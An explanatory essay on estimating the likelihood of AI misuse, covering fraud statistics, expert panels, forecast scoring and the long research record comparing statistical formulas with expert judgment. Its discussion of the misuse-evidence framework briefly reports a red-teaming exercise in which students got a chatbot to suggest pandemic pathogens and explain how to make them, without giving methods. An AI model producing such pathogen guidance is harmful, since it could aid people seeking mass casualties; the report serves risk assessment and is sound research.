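# Statistical Models and Expert Judgment in Estimating the Likelihood of AI Misuse

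## What a misuse probability is and where it can come from

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Examples include cloning an executive's voice to get a payment approved, using a chatbot to help write malicious software, and asking a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Accidents and system errors don't count as misuse, however bad the results. The likelihood of misuse matters for policy. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) note in *The PPOu Framework* that fear of misuse drives arguments over who should have access to powerful models, how strictly to regulate them, and whether to stop building them.

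There are broadly two ways to estimate the probability of AI misuse. Statistical prediction combines information by a fixed rule or a fitted model, so the same inputs always give the same estimate. In expert judgment, a person with knowledge of the field forms the estimate in their head. (Older psychology papers call the first actuarial or mechanical prediction and the second clinical prediction.) Statistical prediction needs past cases, and the records of AI misuse are short and patchy. Experts can give an estimate for any question, but some of those estimates can never be checked.

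### Pinning down the question

Suppose a bank wants to know how likely AI-assisted fraud is to cause more than $1 billion in losses in the United States next year. The closest thing to a record of such losses is the complaints that the public sends to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count complaints that involve AI. It reports 22,364 of these in 2025, with losses of $893,346,472, about a tenth below the bank's threshold.

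The FBI, however, counts a complaint as "AI related" whenever it contains a reference to AI. A victim who never suspects that the voice on the phone was synthetic will not mention AI, while a victim of a sham AI company may mention it even if the swindlers used none. Complainants lost $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025, and $632 million of that is tagged as AI related. The FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved, but the same gap would appear if most of the swindlers had not used it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points to a much wider count, since about 85% of the year's investment losses, $7.28 billion, belong to a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The bank therefore cannot say whether losses passed $1 billion, even in a year that is already over, until it decides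 which frauds count as the event.

The estimate also depends on whose losses are counted. The FBI's IC3 counts only losses reported in complaints. Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults, and Ash (2026), in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, projects from their answers that 15 million adults were scammed in 2025 and lost $68 billion. The FBI's figures for online fraud that year are 452,868 complaints and $17.7 billion, and they include businesses, which Gallup leaves out. The two sources cover slightly different acts, but the gap is too large for definitions alone to explain. More than half of the scams in Gallup's survey cost the victim $500 or less, but the average loss was $5,578, so much of Gallup's dollar total comes from a few very large losses, which makes it less reliable.

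The probability also depends on the time window. If a panel gives an event a 21% chance over five years, and the danger is the same each year, the chance in any one year is 1 − 0.79^(1/5), or about 4.6%. Constant danger is a poor assumption when AI systems are improving quickly, so it is better to avoid converting between windows where possible. The estimate also needs a severity threshold and a rule for whether to add up losses from separate incidents. At Gallup's rate, American scam losses together pass $100 billion in about eighteen months, but a single fraud of that size would be a very different event.

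Misuse likelihood is the probability that someone's deliberate use of AI causes a specified kind of harm, at or above a specified severity, in a given population and period. Analysts usually define risk by both likelihood and severity. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the risk of malicious use as a function of the two, so a low probability may still deserve attention if the harm is large enough.

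### Panels, records and mixtures

A misuse probability can come from a panel of experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, in which participants answer, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. The experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if present practices continue, where catastrophic means, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. This estimate has a defined event, time window and severity, but it is not tied to any observed frequency. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their figures summarise what experts believe.

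Another source is the base rate, which is how often an event happens in a defined population and period. The bank could take the past few years of AI-assisted fraud, work out how often losses passed $1 billion, and adjust for the trend, but the FBI has tagged AI complaints for only one year.

The remaining option is a hybrid model, which takes some inputs from past data and others from experts. The consultancy Deloitte built one in 2024 to forecast American fraud losses. Its analysts drew on historical trends and on colleagues who specialise in fraud. They scored each of the 26 types of fraud that IC3 tracks for its exposure to generative AI, and assigned growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios of AI adoption. They concluded that losses could rise from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. So far the growth looks about right, since IC3 recorded $12.5 billion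 in losses of all kinds in 2023 and $20.9 billion in 2025, close to the path that Deloitte's endpoints imply. But the $40 billion covers fraud both with and without AI, so even if the forecast is accurate, the bank can't use it to work out how much of the loss AI caused.

These sources overlap because human judgment can enter an estimate at two steps, when information is collected and when it is combined. FBI analysts review complaints and assign crime types and adjusted losses, so even a plain count involves judgment. In the Delphi study, each expert weighs the evidence privately, but their estimates are combined by a fixed rule, an average, to give the published 21%. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a fully statistical model that estimates the chance that attackers will be seen exploiting a given software flaw in the next 30 days.

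*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has a formula that makes the division of labour easy to see. The additional harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks is

q × N₀ × P × H

where N₀ is the number of attacks that would happen anyway, q is the number of extra attacks that AI makes possible, as a fraction of N₀, P is the success rate of those extra attacks, and H is the loss from each success. An expert may supply any of the four numbers, or a record may, and in either case multiplication does the combining. If the expert's guess for P is twice what it should be, the answer is twice what it should be, and anyone can see where the error came in. That is harder to do with a single figure that someone has produced in their head. The formula does not quite answer the bank's question, though. It gives an expected loss, and an expected loss of $900 million is compatible with a very small chance of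 passing $1 billion or with a considerable one. To get a probability one has to say how uncertain each factor is.

### Choosing the reference class

A base rate comes from a set of past cases, the reference class, and somebody has to choose it. The complaints of 2025 give quite different answers depending on which drawer of the file one opens:

| Reference class | Complaints | With a reference to AI | Share |
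|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier by email) | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |

The highest share is more than ten times the lowest. A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer events, and sixteen ransomware complaints are few to base an estimate on. None of these shares is the chance that a given person will fall victim to AI-assisted fraud. Calculating that chance requires dividing by exposure, the number of opportunities for harm, such as how many scam calls with synthetic voices people received. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that exposure is hard to observe or record reliably for intentional harms.

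### Telling a good probability from a bad one

A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 20% happen about one time in five. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, so one outcome cannot show that 21% was the wrong probability for catastrophic weapons and cyberattacks by 2030. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a forecaster who always gives the base rate can be well calibrated without knowing which cases are dangerous.

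The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better. When events are rare, a forecaster who has the frequency exactly right can score almost the same as one who thinks the event is impossible. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases end in an event. Someone who says 1% every time is off by 0.99 on ten cases and by 0.01 on the other 990, so the squares add up to 9.801 + 0.099 = 9.9 and the score is 0.0099. Someone who says 0% every time is off by 1 on ten cases and by nothing on the rest, so the score is 0.0100.

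Real skill also barely changes the Brier score. Suppose another forecaster picks out 50 cases that contain five of the ten events, and assigns 10% to those and about 0.5% to the remaining 950. Events are about 19 times as common among the flagged cases as among the others, a difference any fraud department would find useful, but the Brier score improves only from 0.0099 to 0.0095.

*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) compares forecasts of 25% and 0% for an event with a true probability of one in ten. The 0% forecast gets the better expected score, although it rules out something that happens regularly. The same is true of a one-in-a-thousand event and a forecast of one in 400. In general, if the true probability is p, the expected difference in score between a forecast f and a forecast of zero is f² − 2fp, so f scores better on average only if it is less than twice p. Experts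 who overestimate the probability of a rare form of misuse by a factor of three will therefore score worse, on average, than someone who says it can never happen.

Jewson would replace the Brier score with one that rewards forecasts according to the probability they gave to what happened. Under the logarithmic version of that score, the 0% forecaster gets minus infinity as soon as one event occurs. In the example above, the skilled forecaster scores −47.5 against −56.0 for the constant 1% forecast (higher is better), a much clearer margin than under the Brier score. Jewson admits that his case rests on intuition, and it seems too strong. The true probability gets the best expected Brier score, though the score is bad at ranking two forecasts that are both wrong. The logarithmic score can be too harsh, since one confident miss can ruin a long and otherwise excellent record. For rare misuse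 it makes sense to report both.

Luck affects both scores. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) includes simulations in which, with few cases, even perfect predictions sometimes score worse than a constant forecast at the observed rate. Seismologists have the same difficulty with large earthquakes. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulates between 2,000 and 20,000 opportunities for events with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, and computes how often a score could tell competing forecasts apart. Forecasters can run this check before any outcomes are known. For the rarest kinds of AI misuse, it would probably show that scores could not identify the better forecast, so forecasters could skip the comparison.

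### The PPOu framework

Goldstein and Sastry sort evidence about whether an AI system X could be or is being put to a malicious use Y into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. Someone has to think of Y beforehand, by asking experts or going through past incidents, so a misuse that nobody thought of gets no estimate.

Plausibility is whether X can do Y even once. Testers usually find out by red-teaming, which means playing the part of an attacker. A success shows little more than that the probability is not zero. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them, which worried policymakers. But the exercise did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary search engine, and later studies that did produced less clear results. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a better prompt, extra software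 tools or further training might have brought out the ability. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest a safety margin, so that a system that comes close to Y counts as able to do it.

Performance is how well X does Y, how reliably and at what cost, compared with what the attacker would otherwise use. Uplift is the resulting increase in an attacker's chance of success, speed or reach. It affects the likelihood of misuse by making attempts more likely to succeed and by giving people a reason to choose AI for them. The evidence comes from benchmarks, cost models and experiments. In one field experiment, researchers sent letters, some written by people and some by a language model, to 7,132 American state legislators. Their offices answered the AI-written letters only a few percentage points less often than the others, which is good evidence that faking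 public opinion would work but doesn't show whether anybody is doing it. On fraud, the UK's AI Security Institute ran 20,088 tests on fourteen language models for *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) and found that the models gave limited actionable help. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) treats benchmark results as only one factor in how often misuse happens, alongside cost savings and ease of use, and notes that adoption by attackers was still low at the time.

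Observed use is whether people actually do Y with X, and if so who they are, what exactly they do and how often. It is the only direct evidence of frequency. It also corrects analysts' mistaken expectations. In the 1980s, for example, American officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the problem that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. The sources are monitoring by AI companies, journalism and other open-source investigation, and incident databases. All of them miss cases, and if the missed cases differ from the recorded ones, the estimated rate is biased. Collecting more of the same kind of case may make the bias worse.

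The stages inform different factors in the formula for cyberattacks. Plausibility tests show whether the success rate P can be above zero for a given kind of attack. Performance tests help to estimate P and give some hint of q. Observed use is the best source for N₀ and, where the records mention AI, for q. None of these stages can establish next year's values, because attackers who ignored one model may adopt its successor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also acknowledges that the number of attacks may come to depend more on what AI can do than on how many criminals there are. To project the estimate forward, Goldstein and Sastry suggest large surveys of researchers and Delphi panels, which rely on expert judgment for the period the records don't cover.

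## Studies that set formulas against experts in other fields

Researchers have compared formulas with experts for almost a century, mostly on questions such as whether a parolee will reoffend, a student will get good grades or a patient has a blood clot. They take cases whose outcomes they can look up, get predictions for each case from an expert and a formula, and see which came closer. The expert normally knows everything that goes into the formula, and often more. The comparison therefore tests how well each method combines information, which is where the two differ most.

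### The early studies

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) trace the earliest comparison they know of to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 Illinois parolees. He listed 21 facts about each one, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, and counted how many of them experts considered good or bad signs. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. Unlike the count, they also left a sizeable share of cases undecided. Grove and Meehl consider the count the clear winner. That is fair if a parole board mainly wants to know who will fail, but a board more worried about holding people needlessly might have rated the count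 less highly.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed the existing studies, about 20 of them, in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which started the modern debate. In every study the formula did at least as well as the experts, even though many of the formulas were crude and the clinicians in several studies had extra information. Meehl had credited one study to the clinicians, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie.

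In a 1943 study, the psychologist Sarbin compared an equation's predictions of college freshmen's grades with counsellors' predictions. The equation used only the student's score on a college aptitude test and their high school record. The counsellors had both of these, along with an interviewer's notes, an inventory of vocational interests, a personality test, several more aptitude and achievement tests, and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies, siblings and whether the student had a quiet place to study. A counsellor also interviewed each student before classes began. The extra information did not give the counsellors an advantage over the equation. For the 89 women, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with actual grades, against 0.70 for the equation (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). For the 73 men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45.

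Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia had a more lopsided result. Wittman built a scale of 30 items, weighted by the importance earlier studies had given them, and compared it with the forecasts that psychiatric staff made at a conference before treatment. There were 343 patients and five possible outcomes, from full remission to no improvement. The hit rates that Grove and Meehl report for each outcome imply that the scale was right for about 81% of patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. The staff who treated the patients also judged the outcomes, which probably helped the psychiatrists' score. Some of the 30 items were themselves impressionistic, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character, so the scale still relied partly on human judgment but replaced the psychiatrists' way of combining the information.

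### From a tally to a meta-analysis

In 1989 Meehl returned to the question with Robyn Dawes and David Faust. In "Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment", published in *Science*, they argued that formulas are preferable even when they only match experts, because they save time and money. Gottfredson and Moriarty (2006), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, quote the article's concessions that formulas are far from infallible and sometimes achieve only modest results. Dawes, Faust and Meehl also named situations in which a clinician might improve on a formula, such as when the clinician reasons from a theory that frequencies alone cannot reproduce or notices something too unusual to be in the formula.

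A tally of wins leaves out their size, which William Grove and four colleagues estimated in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. Grove and Meehl summarised it in 1996, and the full version was published in 2000. It covers 136 studies in English from the 1920s onwards, with 617 comparisons between a human prediction and a mechanical one. The subjects include medical and psychiatric diagnosis, response to treatment, success in training, parole violation, violence and the bankruptcy of firms. The researchers left out studies in which the two methods had different cases to predict, since one set might have been easier, and studies in which each side had information that the other lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the clinicians had all the formula's data and some more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians.

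Some of the studies reported hit rates and others correlations, so the researchers put both on a common scale. They transformed a hit rate p into arcsin √p and a correlation r into ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), and defined the effect size as the formula's value minus the expert's. For each study they took the median effect size over all its pairs of predictions, so that a study with dozens of comparisons counted only once. An effect size of 0.1 corresponds to hit rates of 60% for the formula and 50% for the expert, or to correlations of 0.57 and 0.50. The transformation stretches the scale near its ends, so an effect size of 0.1 also corresponds to hit rates of 95% and 90%.

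The researchers treated any difference smaller than 0.1 as a tie, a cut-off that Grove and Meehl admit is somewhat arbitrary. By that standard, formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and 64 were ties. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate.

Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature among the eight exceptions that might point to an area where clinicians do better, and found none. They attributed the exceptions to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. That is plausible, but eight studies spread over so many subjects are too few to rule out a real exception in any one subject. In nearly half of the studies, the formula and the experts were about equally accurate, so an organisation that switched to the formula would have gained little accuracy, though it might have saved money.

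Few features of the studies changed the result. The clinicians' experience and years of training made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula. The type of formula mattered more. Weighted linear equations, which give each fact its own fixed weight, did better than unweighted sums. Formulas in which one variable can change the effect of another seemed better still, but almost all of that advantage came from a single large study of a personality test. Without that study, the gain in the hit rate was about two percentage points.

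Ægisdóttir and colleagues published another meta-analysis in 2006, limited to predictions by mental health practitioners. It drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies spanning 56 years. Formulas were again somewhat more accurate overall, and in the most rigorous group of studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes, the advantage was 13%. The advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the type of formula and the amount of information available. Gottfredson and Moriarty take this as further confirmation that formulas outperform clinicians, though it is weaker confirmation than it looks because two reviews of the same literature must share many of their studies.

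A later meta-analysis, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), covers hiring and university admissions. It pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas had much the same information about each candidate. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
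|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as finishing the degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formulas accounted for about 19% of the variation between people and the experts for about 8%, even though many of the experts knew the job and the organisation well. The evidence is thinner for some other outcomes. The experts' figure in the last row is based on only 161 students, and in one of those studies, with 38 students, faculty ratings did clearly better than the formula (0.74 against 0.54). An equation also tends to perform better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formulas no longer did better than the experts on two of the five outcomes,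 although the experts did not do better on any.

### Diagnostic rules in medicine

The strongest contrary evidence comes from medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles, appendicitis and pneumonia. A diagnostic rule uses a few findings about a patient to produce a probability or a recommendation, such as whether to order a scan. The review included a rule only if its developers had derived it statistically and someone had then tested it on patients from another time, place or setting. The rule also had to be applied to the same patients the doctors judged, at about the same point in their care.

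Grove and colleagues had measured accuracy with a single number, while Sanders and colleagues used two. They recorded the share of patients each method cleared, since those patients could avoid further tests, and the share of cleared patients who turned out to have the disease. A good method clears many patients, few of whom have the disease.

In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses, and in 9 of those 36 the rule also raised fewer false alarms. In 8 comparisons the rule missed more than the doctors did. In the remaining 2 it missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

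Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences come from thresholds. If a rule and a doctor are equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones, but the rule orders a scan at a 2% chance of a clot and the doctor at 15%, the rule will miss fewer clots and send many more healthy people for scans. Which is preferable depends on how much worse a missed clot is than an unnecessary scan. The doctors' thresholds also depended on what the researchers asked them. A doctor will say yes less often when asked whether an ankle is broken than when asked whether it needs an X-ray.

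Nearly half the studies in the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues also ended in a tie, so these results don't flatly contradict the earlier reviews. But ties are much more common here, and clear wins for the formula are much rarer. The quality of the studies also makes the results harder to interpret. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two of the four areas they checked. The most common problem would tend to favour the rules, because researchers often applied them to old records and may already have known who was ill.

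The ankle studies had a problem that favoured the doctors. In two of the three, following the rule meant X-raying more patients than following the doctors' own judgment. But in one of these two, the doctors probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray anyway, and in the other they could order one whenever they liked, so they risked little by saying that a patient had no fracture. In a randomised trial in French hospitals, by contrast, patients got X-rays in 79% of cases where doctors applied the rule and in 99.6% of cases where emergency physicians decided for themselves. Experts can therefore behave quite differently in a study than they do when they bear the consequences of their decisions.

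### Predicting who will reoffend

The most public dispute has been in criminal justice, where American courts use software called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It had assessed more than a million offenders since 1998, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared its predictions with those of people who had little or no knowledge of criminal justice. They paid 400 people online to each read 50 short descriptions of real Florida defendants and predict whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and previous offences. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid also showed that a simple equation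 with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

Untrained people matched the software, which is an argument against paying for it. But two inputs predicted nearly as well as 137, as Meehl would have expected, since simple formulas had been performing comparably to experts since 1928.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that Dressel and Farid had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw only a few facts, nearly all of them useful. After every answer they learned whether they had been right, which judges almost never do. Because 48% of the defendants in the data had been arrested again, participants did not have to predict a rare outcome. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four sets of data, and varied all three conditions.

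On the original data, people who received feedback were 64% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate, nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid's. On the other three datasets, the existing tools and a simple statistical model both did better than people. The gap was widest for violent crime. Only 11% of the defendants were arrested again for a violent offence, and COMPAS was right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for people with feedback and 60% for people without it. The participants kept overestimating the risk even though they had repeatedly been told the true rate.

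Predicting that no defendant would commit another violent crime would also have been right 89% of the time, so Lin and colleagues checked how well each method ranked people by risk. One of their data sets covers 1,954 people on probation, 9% of whom went back to prison. When participants had detailed information about each person but no feedback, the half they considered riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by the existing tool and 80% when ranked by the statistical model. When participants had only a few facts about each person, they generally ranked people about as well as the formulas did. Extra information improved the model's ranking but not the participants'.

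None of these participants were experts, so the experiments cannot show how a judge or probation officer would have done. However, Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which tools outperformed judges and correctional officers, and Ægisdóttir and colleagues' finding that formulas were clearly better at predicting violence and other crime. They also note that their participants had an advantage over working professionals, because every fact they saw was relevant and in the same format. A real case file also contains a lot of irrelevant or misleading information.

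### When experts can override the formula

In practice, experts usually see the formula's answer and may depart from it, but researchers disagree about whether they should. Quinsey and colleagues, who wrote a 1998 book on assessing violent offenders, wanted formulas to replace existing practice completely. Gottfredson and Moriarty accept that formulas are more accurate in almost every setting but want probation officers to keep some discretion, because an officer may notice something the formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl object to the compromise of using both. They argue that a researcher can learn from both case studies and statistics, but someone making a prediction about one particular person must still combine the facts either by formula or by judgment.

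A study of 3,246 trainees, published in a 1947 volume edited by Stuit and included in the meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues, compared a formula with interviewers at predicting the trainees' later grades. The formula's score, built from ability tests, had a correlation of 0.50 with grades. The interviewers' predictions had a correlation of 0.41, although the interviewers could see the test scores before making them. They could have matched the formula by repeating what the scores implied, so their own impressions made the predictions worse.

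The medical evidence is more mixed. In five of the comparisons that Sanders and colleagues collected, researchers tested a rule used alone against doctors who knew its result and could overrule it. In two, the rule missed more diagnoses than the doctors while clearing a similar share of patients, so the doctors' discretion helped. In two others, missed diagnoses were similar and the rule cleared more patients, so discretion led only to extra tests. In the fifth, missed diagnoses were again similar and the rule did not clear more patients. Five comparisons are too few to settle whether discretion helps, and none of the studies compared doctors who had the rule with doctors who did not. Sanders and colleagues say a proper test would assign people, ideally at random, to one condition or the other.

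The evidence supports restricting the expert's freedom better than it supports either extreme. In structured professional judgment, the assessor works through a fixed list of risk factors and then reaches their own conclusion. Gottfredson and Moriarty cite a 2005 study of criminal offenders by Douglas and colleagues, in which judgments made this way, using a violence checklist called the HCR-20, were as strongly related to later violence as statistical scores. They also quote the psychologist Darlington, who concluded in 1986 that the most accurate predictions generally come from mixing human judgment and statistics "according to prescribed rules", a condition that overrides at the expert's discretion don't meet.

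### Frequent, recorded and soon known

The outcomes in these studies were common, recorded, and known soon after the predictions. Freshmen get grades within a year. Lin and colleagues had one or two years of records for each offender, and between 9% and 48% of offenders were arrested or imprisoned again, depending on the data set. These records are imperfect, since an arrest is not the same thing as a crime. Grove and colleagues could include only studies that reported how the predictions turned out, which excluded questions with no known answers.

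Hit rates, like Brier scores, would also do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones when events are very rare. If an event happens in one case out of 1,000, a forecaster who always answers "no" is right 99.9% of the time. On the scale that Grove and colleagues used for hit rates, that is only about 0.03 short of a perfect forecaster. They required a difference of 0.1 for a win, so a study comparing the two forecasters would count as a tie. The same would be true of any event that happens in fewer than about one case in 100.

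The number of cases is another obstacle. With 1,954 people on probation and a rate of 9%, Lin and colleagues had about 176 returns to prison for a model to learn from. At a rate of one in 1,000, they would have had about two. Experts would also have few cases to learn from. The participants in those experiments judged rare outcomes much better when they learned the result each time, but a forecaster of rare events almost always learns only that nothing happened. The studies show that unaided people overestimated risk when the rate was around 10%. They cannot show whether specialists would do the same at one in 10,000, or whether a formula fitted to two cases would be any better.

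In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl allowed that clinicians might gain by recognising rare events, by which they meant unusual facts about a particular case that a formula leaves out because they seldom come up. For example, knowing that a parolee has just broken both legs is a good reason to set aside the formula's estimate of the risk of burglary. This is no evidence that anyone can estimate the probability of an outcome that has almost never happened, so the article does not support experts here.

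## Why formulas beat experts, and when they should not

Experts often lose to formulas because they weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. Psychologists study this inconsistency with the lens model, which grew out of Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s and took its present mathematical form in 1964. In Brunswik's account, a person cannot see an outcome directly and has to judge it from a set of cues, as if through a lens.

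### The lens model equation

Suppose a fraud analyst rates several hundred payments for risk, using the same few cues each time, such as the amount and the age of the payee's account. Once the outcomes are in, a researcher can fit two equations to those cues. One predicts which payments were fraudulent, and the other predicts the analyst's ratings. Both are linear, which means that they multiply each cue by a fixed weight and add up the results. The lens model equation then breaks down the analyst's accuracy:

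r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- Rₛ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judge's predictions and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
- G is the match between the two sets of weights, the correlation between the predictions of the two equations. It equals 1 if the judge weighs the cues correctly.
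- C is the value of unmodelled knowledge, the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the judge's predictions that the two equations leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge knows a useful fact that is not among the cues, or uses a real pattern that a weighted sum cannot express.

Suppose the outcome's predictability is 0.6, the judge's consistency is 0.7, the judge's weights are right (G = 1) and unmodelled knowledge adds nothing (C = 0). The judge's accuracy is then 1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A formula that applies the judge's own weights identically every time has a consistency of 1, so its accuracy is 0.60. It accounts for 36% of the variation in outcomes, against 18% for the judge, although it adds nothing to what the judge already believed. Real judges also have an average accuracy of 0.42 in *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*,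 which covers 1,032 people and 43 tasks.

The judge in this example could close the gap with unmodelled knowledge, but only if C were about 0.32. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) pooled 259 task settings from 78 papers and found an average C of 0.05. The average for experts was 0.17, which would raise the judge's accuracy only to 0.52.

A formula built from a judge's weights also repeats any mistakes in those weights. If G were 0.5, the judge would score 0.21 and the formula 0.30. If specialists in AI misuse share a wrong idea of what drives it, turning their views into a formula will remove the noise in their judgments but not the shared error.

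### Goldberg's model of the judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether such a formula works in practice by reanalysing 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients whose diagnoses, psychosis or neurosis, were already on record. The psychologists saw each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted weights that reproduced the ratings as closely as possible, without using the diagnoses.

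For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the person it copied. The advantage also held on new cases. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate than the psychologists 72% of the time. The success of a plain weighted sum is more striking because psychologists at the time believed that the questionnaire's meaning lay in complicated patterns among the scores.

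The gain was small, though. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. Goldberg's figures for the terms of the equation show why. The models gained about 0.07 from perfect consistency but lost nearly 0.05 because they left out the psychologists' unmodelled knowledge. In one group of 181 patients, that knowledge added more than consistency did, and the typical psychologist beat the model by 0.07.

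Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling one of them. The average scored 0.35, and a model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already cancelled most of the noise. A panel can therefore get much of a formula's advantage by averaging its members' estimates, if every member judges every case.

Later reviews mostly agree with Goldberg. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average accuracy of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of them, though most of their settings were laboratory tasks with unusually predictable outcomes. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered 35 studies, all of realistic tasks without feedback. The models again did better overall, with no clear difference between experts and novices. Four of the studies asked people to predict violence by prisoners or psychiatric patients.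 These are the closest to AI misuse because they involve predicting deliberate acts, and the models' advantage in them was between −0.01 and 0.06. On this evidence, a model of an expert on AI misuse might be cheaper than the expert but would probably not be much more accurate.

### Dawes's equal weights

If a judge's rough weights are good enough, perhaps the exact weights hardly matter. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports how well formulas predict when their weights are equal or even random. An equal-weight formula converts each cue to a common scale, reverses it if necessary so that a higher value predicts more of the outcome, and adds the cues up. For the random formulas, Dawes and Corrigan kept the direction of each cue and drew the size of its weight at random, 10,000 times per task. The table gives the average correlation with the outcome.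 The fitted weights come from regression, which chooses the weights that best match known outcomes, and their scores are for cases left out of the fitting.

| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's patients) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
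| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as models of the judges. So the judges' sense of how much each cue matters added little beyond knowing which cues to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes explains the result by a flat maximum, meaning that weights somewhat different from the best ones give nearly the same predictions. For two uncorrelated, standardized cues X and Y, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though the weights are reversed.

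Equal weights beat fitted ones on the student tasks and lost clearly on the psychiatric one, probably because of the amount of data. Regression weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes reports that they need 15 to 20 cases per cue to do better than equal weights on new cases. Goldberg's data had 78 patients per cue, while the Illinois data had nine students.

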